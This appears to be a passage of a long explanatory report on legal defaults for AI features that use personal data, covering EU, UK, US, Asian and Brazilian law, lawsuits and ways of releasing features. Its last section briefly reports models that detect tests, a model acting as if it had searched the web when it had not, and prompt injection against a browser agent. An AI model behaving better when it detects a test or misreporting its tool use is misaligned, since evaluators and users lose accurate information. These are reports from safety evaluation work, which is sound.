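Meta tried this approach with Facebook and Instagram. It planned to start training its models on European adults' public posts in mid-2024, but paused at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. In April 2025, Meta announced that training would start on 27 May. The data would include adults' public posts, comments and conversations with Meta AI, but not private messages between friends. Users could object through a form.

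On 21 May the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, listed the changes Meta had made after their talks, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and measures to filter the data. It didn't declare the training lawful, and it required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working. The regulator often works this way. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary reviews, separate from formal investigations, in which its staff try to influence AI products before they launch in Europe. These reviews may improve a product, but they don't amount to approval.

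A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. It also thought the effect on users was limited, because the posts were already public, Meta had promised to leave out identifiers such as users' names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private.

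Special-category data was the difficult part. The court considered that people who write publicly about their own depression have made the information public themselves, so an exception applies. That exception doesn't cover a man whose sister posts about his depression, because he hasn't made anything public and may not even use Facebook. The court held that the prohibition applies to such data only once the person affected asks Meta to remove the data. It based this on a case about search engines, which have to deal with sensitive results when somebody complains.

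The analogy isn't very convincing. A search engine can remove a link after a complaint, but a company can't easily remove one post from a trained model, and the brother probably doesn't know that the post exists. But the strict reading would make it nearly impossible to train a model on any large collection of ordinary writing. If 2% of a billion posts contain special-category data (an invented figure) and a filter catches 95% of those, a million remain in the training data.

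Regulators have so far looked for a practical compromise. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest filtering out certain categories of data when collecting training data, and avoiding websites that structurally contain certain types. These measures reduce the problem considerably, but they don't solve it if the Court of Justice means its rule on mixed data literally.

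The Cologne ruling carries limited weight. The court made only a provisional assessment in urgent proceedings, and its ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The case also concerned posts that anyone could read. A company that wanted to train on private email couldn't argue that the text was already public, and most of the reasons that persuaded the court wouldn't apply.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, that would explicitly name legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data for AI. It was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The article came with safeguards, and a note from the Council of the EU mentions "an unconditional right to object" and more transparency. The right to object would have been stronger than the one people now have under Article 21.

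In April 2026 the governments explicitly opposed the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A compromise text moved the point to a recital, the explanatory part of a law. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that this gave businesses too little certainty and that member states might interpret it in different ways. By September, a draft from the Irish presidency had restored the article as Article 88bis. ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's protections for children, as well as those on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object.

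On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in detail in *Daten-Omnibus*. The text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would still apply because the article refers to the existing ground. Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object would cover all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

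The Council wants a narrower exception for special-category data. Such data may be in the training material incidentally and as a residue, but a company may not collect them on purpose. If it finds any, it must delete them or, if it can't, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An earlier draft would have excluded data collected through prompts from the exception, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. That exclusion makes sense because the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier contained far too much health information to call a residue.

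The Council's stated reasons are mainly economic. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the package would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. There is also a reasonable legal argument for the article, since companies already train on this ground and a clear rule could prevent years of litigation.

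The Austrian privacy group noyb, whose chairman Max Schrems has won several large cases against Facebook, calls the change "digital expropriation". According to noyb's *AI* (2026), processing in the context of AI would automatically be lawful, even for chats from decades ago and people who have never been customers of an AI company. The group adds that the references to the right to object and to companies' general duties change nothing, because that right and those duties apply anyway.

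"Automatically" goes too far if the balancing test remains. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, criticised the Commission's version more carefully, warning that people could read the article as a presumption that large-scale reuse is legal. That worry seems fair, because a regulator would find it harder to rule against a company whose interest the law names as legitimate, even if the formal test stays the same. noyb is mostly correct about the right to object. The reference may help people whose data a company processes under a contract, to which Article 21 doesn't currently apply, but it falls short of the unconditional right that the Commission proposed.

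The data protection authorities saw no need for the article. According to a summary in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, their joint opinion of February 2026 asked lawmakers, if they kept the article, to clarify the assessment and the right to object and to strengthen transparency. The authorities had more success in opposing a narrower definition of personal data, which would have taken some data out of the GDPR altogether. The Council left the definition unchanged but added a rule that data with the names replaced by codes don't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone.

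Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology in a law that otherwise avoids such rules. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany had been pushing to exempt some companies from the GDPR entirely, so concern for privacy doesn't fully explain the opposition.

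Two smaller changes would also affect defaults. People could refuse cookies on a banner with one click, and the website couldn't ask again for the same purpose for four months. That would limit the repeated requests that wear people down, but only for cookies and similar access to a device, so an AI company could still ask about training every week. The Council would also have companies report a data breach to the regulator only if it is likely to cause a high risk. Today they must report it unless a risk is unlikely. The authorities support this change, but regulators would hear about fewer small leaks, which are sometimes the first sign of a fault in a new feature.

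None of this is law yet. Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its two lead negotiators, who have had more than 1,500 amendments to deal with, disagree openly. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right wants "a real deregulation agenda". In late November, Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported on a survey of 114 compliance professionals in Irish finance, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

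### The British position

British law has the same basic structure, and the ICO has mostly asked companies to assess risks properly instead of telling them which default to choose. The ICO asked Microsoft about Recall's safeguards within days of the product's announcement. It said companies should be open with users, process only the data they need for a specific purpose, and deal with risks before a product reaches the market. Microsoft later made Recall opt-in, though the ICO had not ordered it to.

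The ICO took a similar approach to Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which Snap gave to all its British users in 2023. In October that year the ICO issued a provisional enforcement notice because it thought Snap hadn't properly assessed the risks, particularly to children. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a better assessment, and the chatbot stayed available throughout.

The ICO concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was the only legal ground realistically open to developers who train AI on personal data collected from the web. Developers still have to pass a balancing test, and it counts against them that people usually don't know their data has been collected and so can't object. They also have to explain why they couldn't get suitable data in another way. When Meta went ahead with training on British users' public posts in September 2024, the ICO noted that Meta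 had made it easier to object but said it had not approved the plan.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also created a short list of "recognised" legitimate interests for which organisations can skip the balancing test. The list includes emergencies, crime prevention and protecting vulnerable people, but not AI development.

For children, the British rules come much closer to requiring opt-in. The ICO's Children's Code has applied in full since September 2021 to online services that under-18s are likely to use. Settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company has a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests. The company should use a child's data only for what is essential to the service unless the child switches on optional uses, such as personalising or improving it. Location tracking must be off by default. Companies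 also should not nudge children towards weaker settings.

A company that doesn't know its users' ages has to establish them with reasonable certainty or give everybody the protection meant for children. It could therefore turn the assistant on for adults and off for a 15-year-old only if it can tell them apart.

### The rules applied to an inbox assistant

The table applies these rules to the running example of an assistant that reads an adult's private mail. Several entries are judgements about unsettled law.

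| Use of the mail | Default that the law allows |
|---|---|
| Blocking spam and malicious software | On |
| Drafting a reply when the user presses a button | The button can be there from the start, and the user's press starts the processing |
| Summarising every message automatically | Disputed, and opt-in is much safer |
| Training models on private messages | Opt-in for special-category data, with an opt-out for the rest open to serious doubt |
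| Keeping messages or summaries longer than the feature needs | Off, unless the company has a separate purpose and legal ground |
| Making messages or summaries public | Off until the user acts |
| Combining mail with a large platform's search or social network data | Opt-in in the EU, under the Digital Markets Act |

The Digital Markets Act in the last row is an EU competition law for the largest platforms. It generally requires them to get consent before combining personal data from their main services with data from their other services. It would therefore matter for a link between Gmail and Google Search, whatever the GDPR allows.

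Automatic summaries are the most difficult case, partly because of another law, the EU's ePrivacy Directive. It protects the confidentiality of communications and requires the consent of "the users concerned" before anyone else intercepts or monitors them. Since December 2020 it has covered webmail as well as telephone calls. Lawyers disagree about whether this protection ends when a message reaches the inbox. If it doesn't, the provider needs the recipient's consent to read the message, and perhaps the sender's. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would not remove this obstacle, because the new article concerns the GDPR.

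People have always been free to let a secretary read their letters, and a company might cite this in reply. It is a good argument for allowing the assistant, and it supports opt-in release because the person chose to hire the secretary. With default-on release, the company makes that choice without asking. Google keeps its smart features off by default in Europe and Britain. This fits the cautious reading of the law but doesn't show that the law requires this default.

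Training on private mail is even harder to defend without consent. A company might be able to defend an opt-out for messages about parcel deliveries, but it would have to separate those reliably from messages about health, and an AI system can infer illness from ordinary messages. The Council's exception for incidental data may not help much either, because a company that decides to train on inboxes knows it will collect medical letters.

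In a workplace, the employer usually decides what happens to employees' mail and the provider follows its instructions, so the employer needs a legal ground for using the mail. It usually can't rely on employees' consent, because people who depend on it for a salary aren't entirely free to refuse. A default-on assistant may still be lawful if the employer has a good reason for it and has assessed the risks. But the provider can't treat the employer's decision as permission to use the same mail to train its own models.

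Consent from the account's owner doesn't cover bystanders. Suppose Alice's email to Bob about Carol, from the earlier example, mentions that Carol has cancer. The company can point to a legitimate interest for ordinary facts about her, but none of the exceptions in Article 9 clearly fits her diagnosis. She can object in theory, if she learns that Bob's assistant has processed the message. Read strictly, the law would prohibit the assistant from processing that email under any default, but no regulator appears to have tried to enforce it that strictly.

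## Defaults under the law of the United States and other countries

An American company can generally use personal data as it likes unless a specific law forbids it or the company has promised not to, whereas a European company needs a legal ground for each use. In much of the United States, a company can therefore turn on an inbox assistant for every adult user and leave them to find the setting that turns it off.

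United States federal law requires opt-in consent only in some cases. Hospitals and health insurers need a patient's written authorisation for many uses of medical records outside care and payment. Online services need a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, updated the children's rule in 2025, it said that a service needs a parent's separate consent before giving a child's data to another company to train AI.

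### The federal bill of 2026

Congress considered a general privacy law in 2026 but hadn't passed one by the autumn. House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act on 21 April. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), it would require opt-in for sensitive data and opt-out for other personal data. People could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that leads to decisions with a legal effect. A company that trains its own model on emails about parcel deliveries does none of these things, so its users would apparently have no right to opt out of the training.

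The bill would also limit companies to the data they reasonably need for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected at a hearing in June that a company could collect any data it wanted by mentioning it in a privacy policy. Two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack wanted a "blatant opt-in" before companies share data, and Cliff Bentz said that he scrolls through policies and automatically clicks "yes".

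The biggest dispute is over the bill's effect on state laws. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero explain in *SECURE Data Act* that the bill would override any state provision that "relates to" its own provisions. People in states without a privacy law would gain some protection, but people in Maryland would lose their state's ban on selling sensitive data. Similar disputes helped stop federal bills in 2022 and 2024.

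The bill was still in committee in August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). In late September, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quoted Zweifel-Keegan as calling the chance of a law by the end of the year "vanishingly small". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

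### What the FTC can do about a default

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026) sets out both tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The unfairness test roughly compares benefit (b) with expected harm (p × H), but it also depends on whether people could realistically avoid the harm.

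Neither test forbids default-on release, but such a release can be illegal if the company told users the feature was off.

In 2017, Everalbum added face recognition to its photo storage app, Ever, and switched it on by default for everyone. In 2018 it told users that it would apply face recognition only if they activated it. According to the FTC, this was true only for people in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the EU. Everyone else had the feature on until April 2019, with no way to turn it off. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop technology for business customers.

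In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, Everalbum agreed to delete the face data of people who hadn't expressly consented, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos. It paid no fine, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. But losing a model can cost a company more than a fine would, which gives developers a good reason to address consent before training.

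The FTC can seek fines under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, and Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 over its voice assistant, Alexa. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and didn't fully honour parents' requests to delete them. The order bars Amazon from improving its products with voice data that people have asked it to delete.

A company may also give people no setting to change. According to a 2023 FTC complaint, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did this when it used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of shops without telling customers, and the system wrongly flagged some of them. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. These cases show what the FTC considers illegal, but they all ended in settlements, so no court has confirmed its view.

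In February 2024, the FTC warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms to allow training on data they had already collected. It said that telling customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" could be unfair or deceptive. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) traces this position to a case two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data, without telling them or getting their consent.

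The warning about secret or retroactive changes still leaves companies many options. For example, Anthropic announced its 2025 change to Claude in a pop-up and applied it only to new or resumed chats, so the change was neither secret nor retroactive. A challenger would have to argue that the preselected toggle itself misled people, which is a harder case to make.

### State laws and the user who does nothing

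By June 2026, 22 U.S. states had their own privacy laws, according to Roll Call. If an email provider wants to use messages about people's health to improve its AI, the default for a user who never opens the settings depends on the state.

In Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, a provider generally needs consent before it processes sensitive data. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a user who does nothing has not consented, and Colorado's rules expressly exclude pre-ticked boxes. If users in these states behaved like those in the worked example, this requirement would prevent the provider from processing the health messages of the 75% who leave any default unchanged.

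The three laws have important limits, however. Virginia's covers health data only if they reveal a diagnosis, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a search for a clinic. Colorado's also covers sensitive inferences, but a company can make them about adults without consent if the purpose is obvious and the company does not share them and deletes them within 24 hours. An assistant that summarises a message and discards the result might qualify for this exception, but one that keeps its inferences for longer than 24 hours would not.

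All three laws also have an exception for internal research to develop or improve products, and a company could claim that training a model qualifies. That would be a very generous reading, since it would let the company train on medical messages without consent, and the laws still require the processing to be necessary and proportionate. But until a court or regulator rejects that reading, the consent requirement is a less reliable protection than it seems.

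Maryland relies less on consent. A company may collect or process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary for a product the person has requested, and it may not sell the data. Users who do nothing get the same protection as those who read every setting, which is a big advantage because few people read them all. But someone willing to donate their medical messages to improve a model may not be able to.

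In California, by contrast, companies can use sensitive data until a resident exercises the right to limit that use. Unusually, the state's definition of sensitive data includes the contents of emails and texts, unless the company is their intended recipient. But the right doesn't cover uses that people would reasonably expect from the service they asked for, or data that the company doesn't use to infer things about them. A provider could argue that automatic summaries fall under the first exception and model training under the second.

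Since 2024, Washington State has had a law for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. A company must get consent to collect this data unless it needs the data to provide something the person requested, and it must get separate consent to share the data. The law also covers health information that a company infers from other data, so a shop that guesses from purchases that a customer is pregnant has to comply.

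Illinois requires a company to get a written release, which can be electronic, before it collects a faceprint or voiceprint. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. Texas has a similar law that only the state can enforce, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion. The Texas attorney general said the company had turned the same feature on for all Texans without explaining how it worked.

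Illinois, Texas and Washington, the three states where Everalbum gave users a choice, all had laws on biometric data. So a state law can change a product's default in that state, but the company may keep the old default elsewhere.

*State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 guide from the law firm Wiley, lists new privacy laws that take effect in Louisiana and Oklahoma on 1 January 2027 and in Alabama on 1 May. Delaware will expand its definition of sensitive data to include brain data, certain financial details and inferences that reveal sensitive characteristics. Quinlan adds that Vermont's broader law takes effect in 2028.

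### New laws on training and chatbots

The newer state laws on AI mostly require disclosure and rarely set a default. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required privacy notices to state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. California has, since January 2026, required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Both laws help journalists and researchers more than ordinary users, few of whom will read the documents.

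California began regulating companion chatbots in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. By default, they must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law doesn't require operators to ask users before training on their conversations. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots provides more privacy by default. With a few exceptions, it bars companies from selling or sharing users' health information and messages.

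### When the browser maker chooses privacy

American law also has to address whether silence can count as refusal to share data, as well as whether it can count as agreement.

Several U.S. states require websites to obey a browser signal that opts the user out of having their data sold or used for targeted advertising. The best-known signal is Global Privacy Control. Someone who turns it on doesn't have to opt out on each site separately. But most people leave settings alone, so the signal would reach far more sites if browser makers turned it on by default.

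Colorado generally forbids a browser that comes with a device from sending an opt-out signal by default. Its rules require the user's "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice". In the rules' example, using a preinstalled browser that sends the signal without asking doesn't count as a choice, even if advertisements for the operating system praise its privacy features. A privacy-protective browser that people install themselves may have the signal on from the start. Zimmeck points out that the same browser can therefore be subject to different rules depending on how it got onto the computer.

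The rule stems from the failure of the "Do Not Track" browser signal. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. The advertising industry replied that it didn't have to honour a signal the user hadn't chosen. One of the editors of the Do Not Track standard wrote a change to Apache, a popular program for running websites, that made it ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. The change lasted only a few weeks, but the dispute had already undermined the signal. No law required websites to obey it, and most ignored it.

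Zimmeck thinks the law should be based on what the user could reasonably expect. Apple advertises its products as private, so someone who buys an iPhone has arguably already chosen privacy and would be disappointed if its browser let sites sell their data. A company that makes its money from personal data and doesn't promise privacy could not claim that its users had made this choice. California's rules already count the use of a "privacy-by-design" product as such a choice. From 2027, a California law will require browsers to include an opt-out signal setting.

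Zimmeck also argues that Colorado's rule conflicts with federal law, because a company that advertises privacy and leaves the signal off may be deceiving its customers. This argument is less convincing, because Apple could obey both laws by asking users when they first open the browser, or by making its advertisements more precise. Zimmeck objects to the first option because people would have to turn on something they had every reason to believe was already on. That is a good reason to change Colorado's rule, but it doesn't prove that a company can't comply with both laws.

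Treating a purchase as a choice also carries a risk. If buying a "private" phone means refusing tracking, a company could argue that buying an "AI" phone means agreeing to let the assistant read one's messages. A user who would have preferred tracking gets less relevant advertisements and can switch the opt-out signal off, whereas one who didn't want an AI to read their messages may not be able to undo the harm. It therefore makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a refusal than for consent. Colorado does the reverse for ordinary data by letting companies sell the data of people who have done nothing, while not recognizing opt-out signals that preinstalled browsers send by default.

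The signal also has little effect on AI features. It covers the sale of personal data and targeted advertising, so a provider that trains its own model on its users' mail can usually ignore it.

### Lawsuits over features that were already on

The closest American test of a default-on inbox assistant is *Thele v. Google*, which Gmail users filed in California in November 2025. They claimed that Google used to ask people to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and then switched it on for everyone. They accused Google of using Gemini to read "literally every email and attachment", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Their main claim relied on a 1967 California law against recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved. National Law Review describes the proposed class as everyone in the United States whose communications Gemini had tracked after the change.

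Google denied wrongdoing and argued that the plaintiffs hadn't identified any message that Gemini had accessed or misused. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), she found that the plaintiffs hadn't noticed any sign of Gemini using their data, such as personalised suggestions, and gave them 21 days to amend the complaint.

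Federal courts hear only cases in which someone has suffered a concrete injury. The judge ruled that what Gemini *could* do with people's mail wasn't enough, so she didn't decide whether the default was legal. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, expects this reasoning to matter in other AI cases. The plaintiffs also couldn't get an order against future use, because they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature".

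The ruling puts users in an awkward position, because Google has the records of what Gemini read and they don't. Switching the feature off also doesn't affect data it has already processed. On the other hand, if plaintiffs didn't have to show some injury, anyone with an account could sue over any feature they disliked. A user who could produce a Gemini summary of one of their own emails would presumably have a much stronger case.

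Gmail users suing Google over its Gemini integration have filed an amended complaint, which accuses the company of presenting the feature as opt-in while turning it on by default. MLex's *Gmail users filed amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported the filing on 18 August. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the complaint yet.

In February 2025, a different judge in the same district let a similar claim proceed in *Ambriz v. Google*, brought by people who had telephoned companies that used Google's AI to transcribe and analyse customer calls. The judge held that Google could count as an eavesdropper because it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, whether or not it did so. The two rulings are compatible, since the callers said the AI had processed their own conversations. Together they suggest that a plaintiff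 must show that the AI processed their data before the court will consider what the company could have done with it.

Some accusations about default-on AI settings turn out to be wrong. In January 2025, a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had used private messages to train AI after introducing a training setting that was on by default. The customer dropped the case about a week later, when LinkedIn provided evidence that it hadn't used private messages for training. A clearer notice when the setting was introduced might have prevented the lawsuit.

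Companies face more legal risk when they ignore a user's choice to turn a setting off than when the user never found the setting. In September 2025 a jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data from some 98 million people who had switched off a tracking setting. The case wasn't about AI, and the award comes to only about $4 a person, but the plaintiffs could point to a specific choice that Google had disregarded, which people who never found a setting can't do.

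Two cases from 2026 concern people who could not turn off AI features themselves. In June, Virginia residents sued Google over its Nest cameras and doorbells, which they claim store the faceprints of passersby without consent, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. On 1 December, parents and students asked a Texas court to make Google disable the AI features in its school products. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' side, claims that schools that turn off Google's AI for students will also lose Google Search. If so, the schools have no real choice either. No court has tested either set of claims.

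### India and China

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 doesn't single out sensitive data. Consent to any use must be specific, informed and given through a "clear affirmative action", which rules out preselected toggles. Without such consent, a company may still use data that someone volunteers for a particular purpose, provided it uses the data for that purpose and the person hasn't objected. If a user pastes a blood test into a chatbot to have it explained, the company can therefore use it to give the explanation, but it would struggle to justify training on it under the same rule.

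Unlike the GDPR, the Indian act has no general ground of legitimate interest. Its biggest gap for AI is that it exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. Under the government's November 2025 timetable, companies have until May 2027 to comply with the main duties. The act also faces a constitutional challenge, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, requires separate consent for sensitive data, so a company can't obtain it through a user's agreement to its general terms. The law's examples of sensitive data include health, biometrics, financial accounts and location tracking. The law also requires separate consent before a company passes personal data to another company or makes it public.

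A Chinese technical standard from 2024 allows ordinary chatbots to be trained on what users type if users can opt out, and suggests placing the opt-out no more than four clicks from the main screen. Draft rules for companion-like AI, which the internet regulator published in December 2025, are stricter and would forbid companies to train on users' conversations or sensitive data without separate consent. The distinction is sensible, because people tell a simulated friend things that they wouldn't type into a search box. None of these rules necessarily protects users from the Chinese state, which has wide powers to obtain data from companies.

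### Japan, South Korea and Brazil

In Japan, a company generally needs consent to collect sensitive data such as medical history, but it can use ordinary data for any purpose it has specified. The government has been relaxing the consent requirement to help AI developers. In January, the privacy regulator published a policy for the 2026 revision of the privacy law that would let companies obtain sensitive data from the public web, and share personal data with one another, without consent. They could use the data only to produce statistics, which includes AI development that amounts to the same thing. The reasoning is that a model that learns general patterns does little harm to any one person. That is plausible for many models, but not for one that memorises someone's medical history and repeats it.

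South Korea requires separate consent for sensitive data. In 2024 its privacy regulator issued guidance that accepts legitimate interest as a ground for training on public data if the developer adopts safeguards. The regulator has been stricter about private messages. In 2021 it fined Scatter Lab, the maker of the chatbot Iruda, about 103 million won (roughly $90,000). The company had trained Iruda on 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, who had uploaded their chats to another of its apps for relationship advice. It claimed that these users had agreed to this by logging in, because the terms mentioned developing new services. The regulator disagreed because users would not expect that phrase to cover a chatbot. The other people in those chats had not agreed to any use of their messages.

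On 2 July 2024, soon after Meta began training AI by default on Brazilians' public Facebook and Instagram posts, Brazil's regulator ordered it to suspend the training and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day if it did not comply. The regulator objected to Meta's legal ground, the unclear notices, the difficulty of opting out and the use of children's data. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out under-18s' data. As in Ireland and Britain, the regulator improved the opt-out but did not require opt-in, so adults who did nothing were still included.

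### The rules side by side

The table simplifies laws that have many exceptions, and the entries on AI training include some judgements about unsettled law.

| Jurisdiction | Sensitive data, if the user does nothing | AI training, if the user does nothing | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Companies may use them, except under special rules such as those for children and medical records | Allowed unless it is deceptive or unfair | FTC orders, which can require a company to delete models |
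| Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut | Off without consent | Allowed for ordinary data; off for sensitive data unless the research exception applies | Action by state officials |
| Maryland | Only what a requested product strictly needs | Mostly off for sensitive data | Action by the attorney general |
| California | On until the user limits the use | Allowed, with a limited right to object for sensitive data | State fines; private suits under the wiretapping law |
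| Washington (health data) | Only what a requested product needs | Off without consent | State action and private suits |
| Illinois (biometrics) | Off without a written release | Off without a written release | Private suits for $1,000 or $5,000 |
| India (main duties from May 2027) | Off without consent, with some exceptions | Off without consent, except for data people made public | Fines, but no compensation for users |
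| China | Off without separate consent | Opt-out for ordinary chatbots; opt-in under the draft rules for companions | Fines of up to 5% of turnover, and private suits |
| Japan | Companies may not collect them without consent, with an exception for statistics planned in 2026 | Allowed for ordinary data if the company has specified the purpose | Orders from the regulator |
| South Korea | Off without separate consent | Allowed for public data with safeguards; private messages need valid consent | Fines and orders |
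| Brazil | Off without specific consent or another narrow ground | Allowed for adults' public posts in Meta's case, with an opt-out | Suspension orders and fines |

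## Ways of releasing a feature and what each one reveals

In most countries, the law prohibits a few ways of releasing an AI feature and lets the company choose among the rest. The company can test the feature on made-up emails, pay experts to attack it, invite volunteers, turn it on for a small random group, or give it to everyone. These methods differ in which faults they reveal and how many people they expose to risk, and some of the most useful expose almost no one.

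### Tests before any customer has the feature

The safest test uses no customer data. Engineers fill invented inboxes with fake prescriptions and bank letters, run the assistant on them and check where the text turns up. They can repeat the test after every change, and it is a good way to catch design flaws such as storage that mixes up two accounts. It can't show how often real people leave a summary open on a shared tablet, and it covers only situations that somebody thought of.

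Another, less obvious weakness of invented data is that the model may detect it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will look too good.

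An alternative is to replay real conversations before release. OpenAI takes chats from an older model, removes identifying details, cuts each chat off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or falsely claiming to have used a tool. Customers never see the new answers. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For prohibited content it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. OpenAI piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026.

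The replay can still be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replay predicted that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. Replaying old text also can't show that people misunderstand a "share" button.

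For a privacy feature, the replay has a further drawback because it uses people's messages again. OpenAI used only chats from people who let it use their data to improve its models. A company that deletes each email after summarising it has nothing to replay, so it would have to ask people to donate emails.

Testing gets harder when an assistant can act, because an unreleased model that sends real emails could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the outside tools, and a judge model compared each imitation with the real record. When the imitating model had the original records and a copy of the code, among other aids, the judge picked the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. The tests used programming tasks by OpenAI's own staff, and nobody seems to have published a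 similar test for an assistant that handles email.

Makers of medical software sometimes run a new model in "shadow mode", where it works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models. Shadow mode protects patients from bad advice, but it does much less to protect their privacy because the model still reads the live data.

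Outside researchers can look for flaws that the company's staff missed. The company gives them early access, ideally to accounts filled with invented data, or pays them a bounty for each flaw they can prove. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited researchers to apply for access to unreleased models. In 2026, it also had security firms attack a feature that lets people text an assistant in ChatGPT. Researchers can find design flaws without resembling ordinary users, but they are poor at predicting what a tired person will do with a confusing screen. Bounties also mostly attract reports of the kinds of flaw they pay for.

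### Releasing to some users

In an opt-in preview, the company admits people who ask to join. PPC Land reported that on 26 August 2025 Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that acts inside the Chrome browser with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, and that there was a waiting list. Anthropic later opened it to all paid plans, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns of "inherent risks". One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the assistant in a web page. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the company's safeguards reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, and the feature is off by default for large organisations.

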